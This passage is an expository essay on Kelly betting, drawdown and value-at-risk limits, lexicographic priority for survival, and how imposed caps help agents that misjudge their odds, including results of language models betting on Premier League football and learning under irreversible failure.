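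The condition is also convex, which means any mixture of two acceptable sets of bets is acceptable. Standard software can therefore reliably find the best set, even with many bets on offer.

For the coin that adds 50% to the stake or takes 40% of it, the condition lowers the stake from 25% of wealth to 6.7%. The chance of ever losing 30% falls from 63–70% to 8–10%, and growth falls from 0.62% per round to 0.29%.

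With several bets available, a bettor can do better than shrinking them all equally. Busseti and colleagues tested a case with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes, simulating 100 rounds 10,000 times. The Kelly bettor's wealth grew at a rate of 0.062 per round but fell below 70% of its starting level in 40% of runs. Adjusting R until this happened in only 10% of runs lowered the growth rate to 0.047. Shrinking all the Kelly bets equally to reach the same risk lowered it to about 0.035. In a second example, resembling an investment portfolio, the two methods did equally well, and both cut growth by nearly half.

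The limit sometimes also changes which bets are worth making. In the 19-bet example, the constrained bettor spread money across more bets. But *Risk-Constrained Kelly for Mutually Exclusive Outcomes* (Long, 2026) studies bets where only one outcome can win and the bookmaker takes a margin, as in a horse race. There, under a condition on how the unconstrained solution ranks the outcomes, the limit changes how much the bettor stakes but not which horses the bettor backs.

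This kind of limit protects only the starting wealth. A bettor who triples their money and then loses half of it has not broken it, but a 20% drawdown limit would have stopped them long before that.

### A threshold that shuts the agent down

Nielsen notes that hired traders often lose their jobs after losing about 25% in a year. For these traders, reaching the threshold means they have to stop betting, which the usual Kelly formula leaves out. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, study an agent that stakes a constant share of its wealth over a fixed period, choosing the share that maximizes expected log wealth at the end. If wealth falls to a threshold L, the agent must stop and receives a smaller amount S.

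If wealth moves without jumps, their formula for the expected final log wealth is equivalent to

starting log wealth + (growth rate × expected time before shutdown or the end) − (ln(L/S) × chance of shutdown).

The growth rate peaks at the Kelly stake, so a slightly smaller stake barely lowers it. But the smaller stake clearly reduces the chance of shutdown and extends the expected time before it, so the agent gains by staking a little less than Kelly. A stake above Kelly is worse in all three ways. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best constant stake is always strictly below Kelly if wealth can reach the threshold in the time available.

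Over a very long period, the best stake maximises the growth rate times the chance of never being shut down. For an account that closes at half its starting wealth, that stake is about 60% of the Kelly amount. The chance of closing is then 20%, compared with 50% at the full Kelly stake, and average growth is 67% of the maximum instead of 50%. Capping the stake at 60% of Kelly would therefore raise average growth by about a third for an investor who had staked the full Kelly amount because they forgot the threshold, but would not help one who had already accounted for it.

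An investor who could vary the stake could do better still by staking the Kelly fraction of the wealth above the threshold. They would never reach the threshold, as long as wealth moved without jumps, and would eventually grow at the full Kelly rate. The 33% shortfall therefore comes from keeping the stake constant.

When the loss at shutdown is large enough, the best constant stake first falls and then rises as the period gets longer. It falls at first because extra rounds give the agent more chances to hit the threshold, but over a long enough period the one-off loss becomes small compared with the growth from all the rounds, so the agent can stake more.

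The result can reverse when wealth can jump past the threshold. Zhang and colleagues give an example with a threshold of 100, where an agent with 105 places even-money bets and receives 90 if it is shut down. Losing a 5% stake is enough to trigger the shutdown. Losing a 22% stake would take the agent's wealth to 81.9, but it would still receive 90. The larger stake therefore wins more, while the agent loses the same amount either way. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best stake can exceed the Kelly amount only if a loss can take wealth below what the agent receives on shutdown. Someone else, such as a lender, then has to cover the difference.

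### Caution without a rule

An observer who didn't know about the threshold might mistake good planning for risk aversion. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for this apparent risk aversion. A bettor who wins 55% of even-money bets but stakes 5% because of the threshold, instead of the Kelly 10%, would seem to have a risk aversion of 2 instead of 1, even though they still want to maximize expected log wealth.

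Chen's agent keeps to the safe action near a catastrophe even without logarithmic utility. It values every unit equally and maximises its expected discounted total. In the case where it gains 24 units with probability 65% and loses 30 otherwise, a loss far from the catastrophe lowers the value of the agent's future 2.23 times as much as a win raises it. This is close to the figure in prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, in which people weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

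Chen derives a formula for this ratio. If p is the chance of winning, β the discount factor and r the size of a loss divided by the size of a win, the ratio is

(z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z),

where z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1. If wins and losses were the same size, the ratio would still be 2.14, so most of the asymmetry comes from the catastrophe.

The match with human behaviour shouldn't be taken too seriously. With equal-sized wins and losses and a 55% chance of winning, the ratio is only 1.55. The ratio also leaves out the units the agent gains or loses immediately. When the agent is far from the catastrophe, both changes in future value are tiny, and it takes the risky action.

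An agent that correctly accounts for the threshold is already as cautious as its objective requires, so adding another limit could benefit other parties but not the agent.

### Limits that make the worst losses larger

A badly designed limit can slow growth and also make the worst losses larger. Banks often use value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will exceed only with some stated probability, such as 5%. Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), studied investors who must keep this measure below a fixed level. That constraint limits how often large losses happen, but not how large they are.

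Suppose an investor has $100 and can buy three types of claim, which pay $1 if the market has a good, poor or terrible year respectively. To maximise growth, the investor spends a share of wealth on each type equal to the probability that it pays. Now suppose a rule limits the chance of ending the year with less than $100 to at most 5%.

| Year | Probability | Price of a $1 claim | Final wealth without the rule | Final wealth with the rule |
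|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 60% | $0.42 | $142.86 | $127.47 |
| Poor | 35% | $0.42 | $83.33 | $100.00 |
| Terrible | 5% | $0.16 | $31.25 | $27.88 |

To meet the rule, the investor must have $100 after a poor year, which means spending $42 on that outcome instead of $35. The extra $7 comes from the money for the other two outcomes. The rule allows a loss of any size in the terrible year, so the investor cuts protection there too. The growth rate falls from 9.6% to 8.5%, and the worst loss rises from about $69 to $72.

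Basak and Shapiro prove that this pattern holds for a wide range of preferences. The investor insures against moderate losses and leaves the worst outcomes uninsured, because those are the most expensive to insure against. Large losses, when they happen, are then larger than they would have been without the limit. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of losses instead, and find that this makes losses smaller than they would be without any limit.

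Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg extended the analysis to a market where some investors face such limits, and found that the limits tend to reduce market volatility but can make extreme losses more likely. Basak and Shapiro's own market model is less favourable to the limits, with volatility rising when prices are falling.

Whether a limit on the probability of loss makes the worst losses larger depends partly on how often someone checks it. Basak and Shapiro's investor has to meet the limit only once, for wealth at the end of a period, and can plan from the start to leave the worst outcomes uninsured. *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits* argues that earlier models were either static or inconsistent over time, and finds that these concerns don't apply to a trader in a dynamically consistent model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) find that the risk of sudden price jumps also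 eases the problem, by moving the investor closer to insuring against every loss. A bank that checks the limit only at the end of a long period, however, gives its traders a reason to leave the worst outcomes uninsured.

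## Should survival have absolute priority over gain?

Lexicographic priority is the strictest way of putting survival first. The agent ranks its options by their chance of ruin and considers gain only when two options are equally safe, just as dictionaries order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No gain, however large, can offset any added chance of ruin. Such an agent would choose a certain $1 over $1 billion with a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

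Expected utility theory normally excludes rankings that give survival absolute priority over gain. Its continuity axiom requires that if someone prefers $1 billion to $1, and $1 to death, then some gamble between $1 billion and death is as good as $1. Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, doubts that every reasonable ranking must satisfy this axiom, because many people think nobody should risk a terrible outcome for a minor benefit, whatever the odds.

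### Roy's safety-first rule

The economist A. D. Roy proposed a related rule in 1952. An investor names a disaster level d and chooses the investment with the smallest chance of returning less than that. Investors rarely know the exact chance, so Roy worked with the average return μ and the standard deviation σ. Pav (2015), in *Safety Third*, explains the derivation. When μ is above d, Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, gives

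P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (μ − d)².

The investor makes this bound as small as possible by maximising

(μ − d) / σ.

Gain counts in this formula because a higher average return is further above the disaster level. Suppose investment A returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and investment B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 13%. With a disaster level of −15%, A scores 2.0 and B scores 2.08, so the investor chooses B even though it fluctuates more. With a disaster level of −25%, A scores 3.0 and B scores 2.85, so the investor chooses A.

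If disaster means ruin and the investor knows the exact probabilities, Roy's rule is the same as the first step of lexicographic priority. But Roy lets the investor set the disaster level anywhere, and this can reverse the advice. In the betting model of *Large deviations and portfolio optimization*, someone minimising the chance of a large loss should stake nothing. The gambler who had 10 units and owed 20 by morning, though, was already below the disaster level, so the "safest" plan was to stake everything.

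Even an agent that cares only about survival may need to take financial risks. In an example from *Exact solution of the ruin problem in the Cramér–Lundberg with proportional investments* (2026), an insurer that starts with no capital and makes no risky investments has a 90.9% chance of ruin. Moving reserves into a risky asset lowers this chance until the asset makes up about 66% of the reserves, after which the chance rises again.

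Pav notes that Roy's rule shares the main weakness of value at risk, which is that it ignores how large the worst losses are. The formula can also lower an investment's score when its possible gains increase. If the disaster level is 0, an investment with an average return of 0.1% and a standard deviation of 1% scores 0.1. Adding a one-in-10,000 chance of a 25% bonus can only help the investor, but it lowers the score to just over 0.099 because the standard deviation rises proportionally more than the average.

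### Crossing the street

Someone who crosses a street to buy a newspaper slightly increases their risk of being killed. If survival has lexicographic priority over gain, no newspaper, job or visit to a friend is worth that risk. Staying at home also carries some risk, so the person would have to find the activity with the lowest risk of death and do only that.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that every theory with an absolute priority has trouble handling risk. Such a theory forbids almost everything if it rules out any action with some chance of the bad outcome, but it almost never applies if it rules out only actions certain to cause that outcome. The remaining option is to tolerate risks up to some threshold.

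### When every option is risky

A ban on all risk of ruin can leave an agent with no permitted action, as with Chen's agent near the catastrophe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) makes this objection to the strong precautionary principle, which calls for regulating activities even without proof that they are likely to cause significant harm. Because inaction also creates risks, he concludes that the principle "leads in no direction at all".

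Lexicographic priority avoids this problem because it ranks risks instead of banning them. Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medicines would cure the disease, but they have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-10-million chance of killing the patient. A ban on any risk of death rules out all three medicines and also rules out leaving the patient untreated. Giving death an infinite penalty makes all the options equally bad, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. Lexicographic priority correctly picks the third medicine.

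An agent that gives survival absolute priority over gain would choose the medicine with the lowest risk of death, even if that medicine blinded the patient and another would preserve the patient's sight while adding only a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

### Who sets the tolerated risk?

Most people would accept some small risks. Smith's example is a short drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, with a one-in-10-million chance of a fatal accident. He suggests that a person may ignore risks below a threshold, such as one in five million.

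Choosing the threshold then brings back the trade-off between survival and gain. If the threshold is one in a million, an agent may take a risk of 0.9 in a million to gain a dollar, but not a risk of 1.1 in a million to gain a billion. Anyone who finds this unreasonable will want to raise the threshold when the gain is large enough.

The period the limit covers matters too, as it did for the delivery robot. A 1% limit over a whole life would allow about 100,500 of these short drives, but someone who used up a 1% limit every year would have a 37% chance of surviving a century.

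Huemer objects that a threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. With a limit of 1%, an agent may take either of two 0.8% risks but not both, because together they add up to about 1.6%. For survival, this seems less paradoxical than Huemer suggests, because a limit on total risk works like a budget. Someone with $10 can afford either of two $8 books but not both. The drawback is that whether the agent may take a particular risk depends on every other risk it takes during the period the limit covers.

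Ignoring small risks one at a time can also go wrong. Smith imagines 10 million identical-looking pills, one of them poisoned and the rest painkillers. The chance of picking the poisoned one is below the threshold of one in five million, so a person could ignore it and give a friend a pill for a headache. Worse, if one treats each pill as a separate outcome, the probability of every outcome is below the threshold, and ignoring them all leaves none to consider. Smith proposes ignoring risks based on how abnormal the outcome would be rather than how improbable it is.

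Another approach is to give survival an explicit weight. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) describes a model by Levy and Levy in which an investor maximises a weighted average of utility and the chance of avoiding disaster. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 1%. Raising the chance of disaster by one percentage point is worthwhile only if utility rises by more than 0.99. No gain can make up for an increase of more than about 1.01 points, so this investor gives survival absolute priority over gain when the added risk is above that level, but will accept a smaller risk for a large enough gain.

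### The argument from irreversible harm

Taleb and colleagues argue for giving survival absolute priority only when ruin would be both irreversible and systemic, as in the extinction of humanity. They measure harm partly by how long it lasts. Extinction lasts forever, so they treat its harm as infinite and conclude that no finite gain can justify any real chance of it.

This narrower claim doesn't forbid crossing the street. Taleb and colleagues point out that pedestrians look before they cross, that one person's fatal mistake doesn't spread to everyone else, and that every human life ends anyway. They leave most personal risks to individual preference and accept cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear energy, because an accident would be local. Their argument therefore gives no reason for a single gambler, insurer or robot to put survival above everything else.

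Treating even extinction as an infinite harm causes problems. By the same measure, a discovery that improved life in every future year would have an infinite benefit. An infinite harm also makes a one-in-five chance of extinction exactly as bad as a one-in-10-million chance.

The future lost to extinction may be finite. If humanity faced a 0.1% risk of extinction every year from other causes, it could expect to last about 1,000 more years. An additional one-in-a-million risk of immediate extinction would shorten that expected future by about nine hours. This loss is serious, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

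Taleb and colleagues also need something like a threshold. They write that some classes of risk are "practically of probability zero", because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations.

On the risks of inaction, they warn that actions meant to prevent a disaster often create new dangers, so it is usually wiser to remove the cause of the threat. They compare citing the risk of famine to justify genetically modified crops with urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. This caution is reasonable when people are causing the threat and can stop, but not every threat is like that. Suppose an asteroid has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and a mission to deflect it would reduce the total risk to 0.1%, including the risk that the mission makes things worse. A ban on every action that could cause extinction would forbid the mission, while a rule that minimises the total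 chance of extinction would require it.

### Can survival's priority be derived?

Kirk (2026), in *Continuation—Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, tries to derive the priority of survival from the need for a well-defined way to compare plans. Once a game has ended in irreversible failure, its rules don't determine any further payoffs. A modeller can assign a zero or a penalty, but the ranking of plans then depends on that choice. Kirk therefore requires a ranking that meets three conditions.

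1. Changing the payoffs assigned to failure doesn't change the ranking.
2. Two plans rank equally if they lead to the same histories whenever the agent survives forever.
3. Among plans with the same chance of surviving to each date, the better plan is the one with the higher expected discounted payoff, given that the agent survives forever.

Kirk concludes that any such ranking must compare survival first and payoffs second.

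The derivation doesn't require unbounded stakes, because Kirk discounts future payoffs and doesn't assume that they can grow without limit. It does use an infinite horizon, since it counts payoffs only in histories where the agent survives forever. De Finetti's insurer, which is certain to fail eventually under its best plan, would score minus infinity however much it had paid its owners. But the argument would have the same structure if we replaced "forever" with "until a fixed date", as Kirk does informally in an example about bank runs.

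More seriously, the three conditions don't force survival to come first. An agent could toss a coin at the start and take a fatal action if it lands tails. Whenever this agent survives, its history is the same as that of an agent that never takes the fatal action. The two plans therefore rank equally under the second condition, although the coin-tossing agent is only half as likely to survive.

Kirk's proof in fact applies this condition only to plans with the same chance of survival. This removes the absurd result but still allows trade-offs between survival and payoff. For example, suppose each plan's score is its chance of surviving forever multiplied by its expected payoff given survival. This score meets all three conditions as the proof uses them, but it ranks a 99% chance of survival with a payoff of 100 above certain survival with a payoff of 1.

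Kirk also argues that no single score can be continuous, be unaffected by the scale of payoffs, and also let even the smallest survival advantage override any difference in payoffs. But the last requirement is already a form of absolute priority. Kirk acknowledges that a single score can work if one drops any one of the three.

Kirk's method of comparing survival odds can also produce strange advice. It ranks plans by their chance of surviving the first period and uses later periods only to break ties. Suppose one plan has a 1% risk of failure in the first period and none afterwards, while another is safe in the first period but certain to fail in the second. The second plan ranks higher. Kirk allows other measures, such as the chance of never failing, which would reverse the choice, so someone still has to decide the period over which survival counts.

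### When a hard rule and a large penalty agree

Survival can be the rational choice even without absolute priority. *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (Kirk, 2025) studies a powerful party that extracts value from a weaker one, as a dominant state might from its client. The client can't leave but can put in less effort, and too much extraction can make it collapse for good.

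Kirk proves that if the finite penalty for failure is large enough, the powerful party avoids any risk of collapse in every stationary equilibrium (one where behaviour depends only on the current state). The proof assumes that payoffs are bounded, a completely safe action is always available, and every unsafe action has some minimum chance p of causing failure.

A simple calculation shows how large the penalty may need to be. Suppose each period's payoff lies between −u and u, and the discount factor is δ. Playing safe forever is worth at least −u/(1 − δ). Taking an unsafe action is worth at most u/(1 − δ), minus p times the penalty M. The agent will therefore always play safe if

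M > 2u / (p(1 − δ)).

With u = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty above 20,000 is enough if every unsafe action has at least a 1% chance of causing failure. If the minimum chance is one in 10 million, the figure rises to 2 billion. A much smaller penalty often works, and a far-sighted agent may need none.

Under these assumptions, a ban on ruin and a large enough penalty lead to the same actions, as in the deterministic systems that Massiani and colleagues studied. The penalty may still have to rise if payoffs do. If no action is safe, a complete ban rules out every option. An agent that gives survival lexicographic priority then takes the action with the lowest risk, while one that faces a penalty may accept a slightly higher risk for a large gain. A ban that tolerates some risk can also permit plans that no penalty would single out, as in the counterexample from Massiani and colleagues.

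The penalty also has to use the same measure of survival as the rule. Kirk's 2026 paper states that ever larger penalties lead to the same equilibria as giving survival priority, but this is not true for the two plans above. Under the paper's formula, the penalty is 0.01M for the plan with a 1% risk in the first period and 0.5M for the plan that is certain to fail in the second period. A large penalty therefore favours the plan with the 1% risk, while Kirk's ranking favours the plan that is certain to fail in the second period.

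The two approaches also differ when an agent can make its risk as small as it likes. Suppose the delivery robot can drive faster and earn an extra 100√p points on a trip by accepting a chance p of destruction. If destruction costs M points in total, including lost future deliveries, the best risk is

p = (50/M)².

With the penalty M at 10,000, the robot accepts a risk of one in 40,000 per trip. Raising M to 100,000 lowers the risk to one in four million, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, because the first small increase in speed always adds more reward than expected penalty. Lexicographic priority for survival would keep the robot at its safest speed. At such low risks, the penalty works as intended only if the robot can distinguish a risk of one in four million from one in 40,000.

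## Limits as protection against the agent's own misjudgement

A limit can raise the growth of an agent that has the right goal but the wrong beliefs about its odds. Suppose an agent can bet again and again at even money and wants its wealth to grow as fast as possible. It thinks it wins 56% of the time, so it stakes 12% of its wealth, the Kelly fraction for that chance. In fact it wins 52% of the time and should stake 4%. Its growth rate is

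0.52 × ln(1.12) + 0.48 × ln(0.88) = −0.0024,

so its wealth shrinks by about 0.24% per bet. If a rule caps the stake at 5%, the growth rate becomes

0.52 × ln(1.05) + 0.48 × ln(0.95) = 0.00075,

or nearly 0.08% per bet, close to the highest rate possible. If the agent was right about its 56%, however, the same cap costs it about a third of its growth rate. The table shows both cases for an agent that starts with $100.

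| True chance of winning | Growth per bet, no cap | Growth per bet, 5% cap | Median after 1,000 bets, no cap | Median after 1,000 bets, 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | −0.24% | 0.08% | $9 | $212 |
| 56% | 0.72% | 0.48% | $136,000 | $11,600 |

The uncapped agent loses money although it really does have an advantage. Grady and colleagues give a formula that explains why. When the odds include no bookmaker's margin, a Kelly bettor's growth rate is

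D(truth, odds) − D(truth, belief),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a set of probabilities is from the true one. Even-money odds imply a 50% chance, which is two percentage points from the truth, while the agent's belief is four points from it. The two divergences are 0.08% and 0.32%, and the difference is the 0.24% loss. The agent sees correctly that the odds are too generous, but it is further from the truth than they are.

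### How wrong the agent has to be

For small even-money bets, lowering the stake from f to a cap c changes the growth rate by about

(f − c) × ((f + c)/2 − f*),

where f* is the true Kelly fraction. The cap therefore raises growth when f* is below the midpoint between the stake the agent wants and the stake it may have. With 12% and 5%, the midpoint is 8.5%, which is the right stake for someone who wins 54.25% of the time. An agent that believes 56% has to be overestimating its chance by more than 1.75 points for the cap to help. A looser cap of 10% helps if the overestimate is more than half a point, but if the true chance is 52% it still leaves wealth shrinking by 0.10% per bet.

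Whether a cap on stakes helps depends on the direction of the agent's error as well as its size. An agent that underestimates its advantage already stakes too little, and a cap can only make it stake less.

The agent may be wrong about some bets and right about others. Growth is linear in the chance of winning, so only the average chance across the bets that the cap affects matters. If some of the agent's "56%" bets really win 52% of the time and the rest win 56%, the 5% cap raises growth once the 52% bets make up more than about 44% of them.

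An agent can overestimate nearly every bet it makes even if its errors average out to zero. Suppose every bet on offer has a 52% chance of winning, but the agent estimates 48% for half of them and 56% for the other half. Its estimates are right on average, but it skips the bets it thinks are bad and stakes 12% of its capital on each of the others, so it has overrated every bet it makes. Anyone who searches many bets for the best ones has this problem to some degree.

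### Why overestimating costs more

The next table keeps the true chance at 52% and varies what the agent believes.

| Believed chance | Stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0 | 0 |
| 48% | 0 | 0 |
| 51% | 2% | 0.06% |
| 52% | 4% | 0.08% |
| 53% | 6% | 0.06% |
| 54% | 8% | 0 |
| 56% | 12% | −0.24% |
| 60% | 20% | −1.23% |

An error of one point costs about the same in either direction, but overestimating by four points costs four times as much as underestimating by four, and at eight points it costs 16 times as much. Underestimating can at worst stop the agent from betting, which forgoes 0.08% per bet, whereas the cost of overestimating keeps rising with the error.

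This asymmetry depends on the agent being unable to bet on the other side. If it could bet on either side at even money, it would stake 4% on the wrong outcome when it believed the probability was 48%, and a four-point error in either direction would cost about the same. A bookmaker's margin makes such bets less attractive.

False certainty is the extreme case of misjudgement. A bettor who is sure of winning stakes everything and, if the bet really wins 99% of the time, is certain to go broke eventually. Simply banning bets of the bettor's entire wealth can therefore raise growth, although the ban does nothing for a Kelly bettor who knows the odds. If the rule makes the overconfident bettor keep back 2% of their wealth, it restores the full Kelly growth of 89% per bet. Even a rule that is far too strict can help, since keeping back half gives growth of 48% per bet.

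Most overestimates are less extreme, and practitioners guard against them by staking a fraction of the Kelly amount. According to Grady and colleagues, the professional gambler Bill Benter did this when he used a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races, to make his results less sensitive to errors in his estimates. He also combined the model's probabilities with those implied by the public's odds.

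The two methods are closely related. On a single bet that either wins or loses, staking a share w of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full Kelly amount for a chance of

w × own estimate + (1 − w) × chance implied by the odds.

Betting half Kelly on the agent's 56% estimate is the same as betting full Kelly on an estimate of 53%. The right fraction of the Kelly stake depends on how often the agent is wrong. If half of its "56%" bets win 56% of the time and half win 52%, they win 54% on average, and the best stake is 8% of its capital, two thirds of what the agent would have staked. An agent that knew its own record could make this correction itself.

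### Tests on real odds

Uhrín and colleagues tested several such limits on 2,700 horse races, 16,000 basketball games and 32,000 football matches. Their prediction model for horse racing was slightly more accurate than the odds, while their models for basketball and football were less accurate. The researchers tuned each strategy on one part of the data and tested it on the rest, in 1,000 runs that reshuffled the games and left out a random tenth. The table shows the median final wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

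| Strategy | Horse racing | Basketball | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 4.11 | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Fractional Kelly | 3.39 | 2.40 | 10.05 |
| Fractional Kelly with a maximum bet | 3.49 | 2.30 | 10.03 |
| Kelly with a limit on the chance of a large loss | 3.30 | 2.21 | 10.25 |
| Kelly for the worst plausible probabilities | 2.97 | 1.39 | 6.20 |

Every limit lowered the median outcome when the model's predictions were more accurate than the odds. When they were less accurate, the full Kelly bettor fell below a ten-thousandth of the starting money in every run, while every limited strategy made a profit in the median run. Adding a maximum bet to fractional Kelly made little difference, and Uhrín and colleagues call the evidence on that addition inconclusive.

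A bettor can profit from a model that is less accurate than the bookmaker, probably because fractional Kelly in effect averages the two sets of probabilities. If the model and the bookmaker make different mistakes, the average can be closer to the truth than either. Uhrín and colleagues warn that this doesn't always work, and that in some situations no strategy can make a profit.

The 1,000 runs also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent runs would, because they all reuse the same games. And the people who set these limits could use thousands of past results to learn how large the stakes could safely be.

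### Wrong constraints that help investors

A limit can help even when the person who sets it knows nothing about the particular mistake. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, studied investors who are barred from short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The ban often helped in practice, although earlier work by Richard Green and Burton Hollifield implies that it should do harm. They argued in 1992 that the best portfolios really do contain large short positions when a single factor drives most share prices.

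For example, two shares might have the same average return but standard deviations of 20% a year for share A and 25% for share B, with a true correlation of 0.85. The portfolio with the lowest risk puts 114% of the investor's wealth into A and sells B short for 14%, which gives a standard deviation of 19.9%. If the investor has only a few years of data and estimates the correlation at 0.95, the lowest-risk portfolio seems to be 200% in A with B sold short for 100%. The investor expects this portfolio to have a standard deviation of 18.0%, but its true standard deviation is 22.9%.

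If a rule forbids short selling, the investor puts everything into A and gets a standard deviation of 20.0%. The rule is wrong, because the best portfolio includes a short position, but it is much less wrong than the investor's estimate. Since growth falls by about half the variance, the ban adds roughly 0.6 percentage points a year to this investor's growth rate. If the investor had estimated the correlation correctly, the ban would have raised the standard deviation by only 0.1 points.

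The ban has the same effect here as lowering the estimated correlation to 0.80, which is closer to the truth than 0.95. Jagannathan and Ma prove more generally that the lowest-risk portfolio under such constraints is the one an unconstrained investor would choose after adjusting the risk estimates. Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang, in *A Note on “Risk reduction in large portfolios”*, restate this result and correct the proof of another.

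A looser rule can work better than the strictest one. In the example, allowing short positions of up to 20% would have reduced the standard deviation to 19.9%, almost exactly the minimum.

### Language models that bet on football

KellyBench, a football-betting test by Grady and colleagues, gives many examples of agents that misjudged their odds. Five language models each bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times.

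| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs that lost everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |

On the first matchday, a prediction script written by Claude Opus 4.6 gave newly promoted Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions. The bookmakers' odds implied 12.5%. Full Kelly would have staked 31.5% of the money on Burnley. The script staked a quarter of that, £17 out of £220, and Burnley lost. If the odds were right, a long series of such bets would shrink the money by 17% per bet at full Kelly and by 1.7% at quarter Kelly, so the smaller stake would avoid most of the loss, but the best choice would be not to bet. The model later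 rebuilt its predictions to draw on the bookmakers' odds, and it finished the run with almost as much money as it had started with.

In its most profitable run, Opus chose to bet quarter Kelly with a cap of 8% of the money. Because of a data error, its strategy had appeared to return 9,858% on past seasons. Grady and colleagues credit the cautious stakes for the profit, but this was only one run, and luck could also explain the result.

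Small stakes didn't always prevent ruin. The GLM-5 run that lost everything was also using quarter Kelly, and it lasted until the 76th matchday. One Gemini run bet 38% of its money on the second matchday, spread over 13 bets. They averaged about 3% each, so a 5% cap on single bets might have allowed nearly all of them.

In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when betting. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct fractional Kelly function, struggled to format its commands, and then accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. The betting tool accepted any stake up to the whole bankroll. A lower limit built into the tool would have blocked this bet despite the model's mistake.

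These results don't show how much a limit would have helped, because Grady and colleagues didn't compare runs with an imposed limit to runs without one. Runs with more sophisticated strategies went broke less often, but good staking itself counts toward the sophistication score.

They also name poor prediction, rather than poor staking, as the main cause of the losses. On the bets they placed, all five models were less accurate than the odds. The bookmakers' 5.3% margin added to the losses, because a bet they rate at 50% pays a profit of only about 90p per pound staked. At those odds, the agent that wins 52% of the time but believes 56% has no advantage left. A 5% cap would slow its losses from 0.31% to 0.17% per bet, but no cap could make its bankroll grow. In one run, GPT-5.4 rightly concluded that it couldn't beat the odds, so it bet a penny at a time on 60% of matchdays.

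A person with two years' experience building football models made a 5.1% profit on 39 bets, although by their own estimates they had a 38% chance of losing money overall.

Newer language models may do better, and models of this generation did well in some other settings. In *YC-Bench* (2026), 12 models ran a simulated startup for a year, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned 200,000 into 1.27 million on average. But only three of the 12 consistently finished with more money than they started with. Failure to detect hostile clients accounted for 47% of the bankruptcies, so misjudgement was a major cause of ruin there too.

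### When the limit is the mistake

Whoever sets a limit can also be wrong. For an agent that believes its chance of winning is 56% when it is really 52%, a fairly large mistake in setting the cap does little harm. Any cap below about 8% of wealth per bet keeps its wealth growing, and even a 1% cap gives growth of 0.035% per bet. But if the agent is right about the 56%, the 1% cap reduces its growth rate by 84%.

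A supervisor who sets limits doesn't have to know more than the agent, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose the true chance is always 52%, and the agent and supervisor each independently estimate it at either 48% or 56%, with equal probability. The supervisor caps each stake at the amount they would bet. Without the cap, the agent bets half the time and loses an average of 0.12% per opportunity. With it, the agent bets only when both estimate 56%, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average loss halves. If the supervisor relies on the same data and model as the agent, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the cap won't help when they do.

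A supervisor also needs a long time to find out whether the agent is right. Telling a 52% chance of winning from a 56% chance, with a 5% risk of error either way, takes about 1,700 bets. GPT-5.4 placed 115 per season on average, so that would take about 15 seasons. If the true chance is 52%, the typical uncapped agent has lost 98% of its money by then, while the typical agent with a 5% cap has more than tripled its money. But if the true chance is 56%, the typical capped agent has less than a sixtieth of what it would have had without the cap.

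## Learning where some mistakes cannot be undone

An agent that overestimates its chances on small bets can correct itself after enough results, but it cannot use what it learns by falling into a trap. A ban can therefore help a learner a great deal, as long as whoever sets it knows where the traps are.

Researchers measure how well a learner does by its regret. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines regret as the expected return of the best policy for the environment minus the learner's expected return. Over 10,000 time steps, a delivery robot that plans perfectly earns about 41,700 points in expectation, by taking the safe route until the last 800 steps. A robot that always goes through the crowd earns 8,910, so its regret is about 32,800 points. Over 20,000 steps, its regret is about 72,800. A learner has low regret if its regret per step falls towards zero as the number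 of steps grows. A robot would still meet this standard if it wasted its first 100 trips and then planned perfectly, but not if the crowd destroyed it.

Most learning algorithms achieve low regret by trying every action often enough to find out what it does. The proofs must therefore assume that the learner can make up for any mistake later. Some assume that it can get from any state to any other, while others assume that it is restarted at regular intervals. Baumann and colleagues give a weaker condition under which the best policy's average over time matches its average over possible outcomes. Every state must be "escapable", meaning that the agent can leave it and get back to the states where the best policy operates, which a wrecked robot cannot do.

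Some researchers instead compare the learner only with the best it could still do from its current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that, by this standard, an agent that has permanently ruined its prospects counts as successful, because no policy could do better from there.

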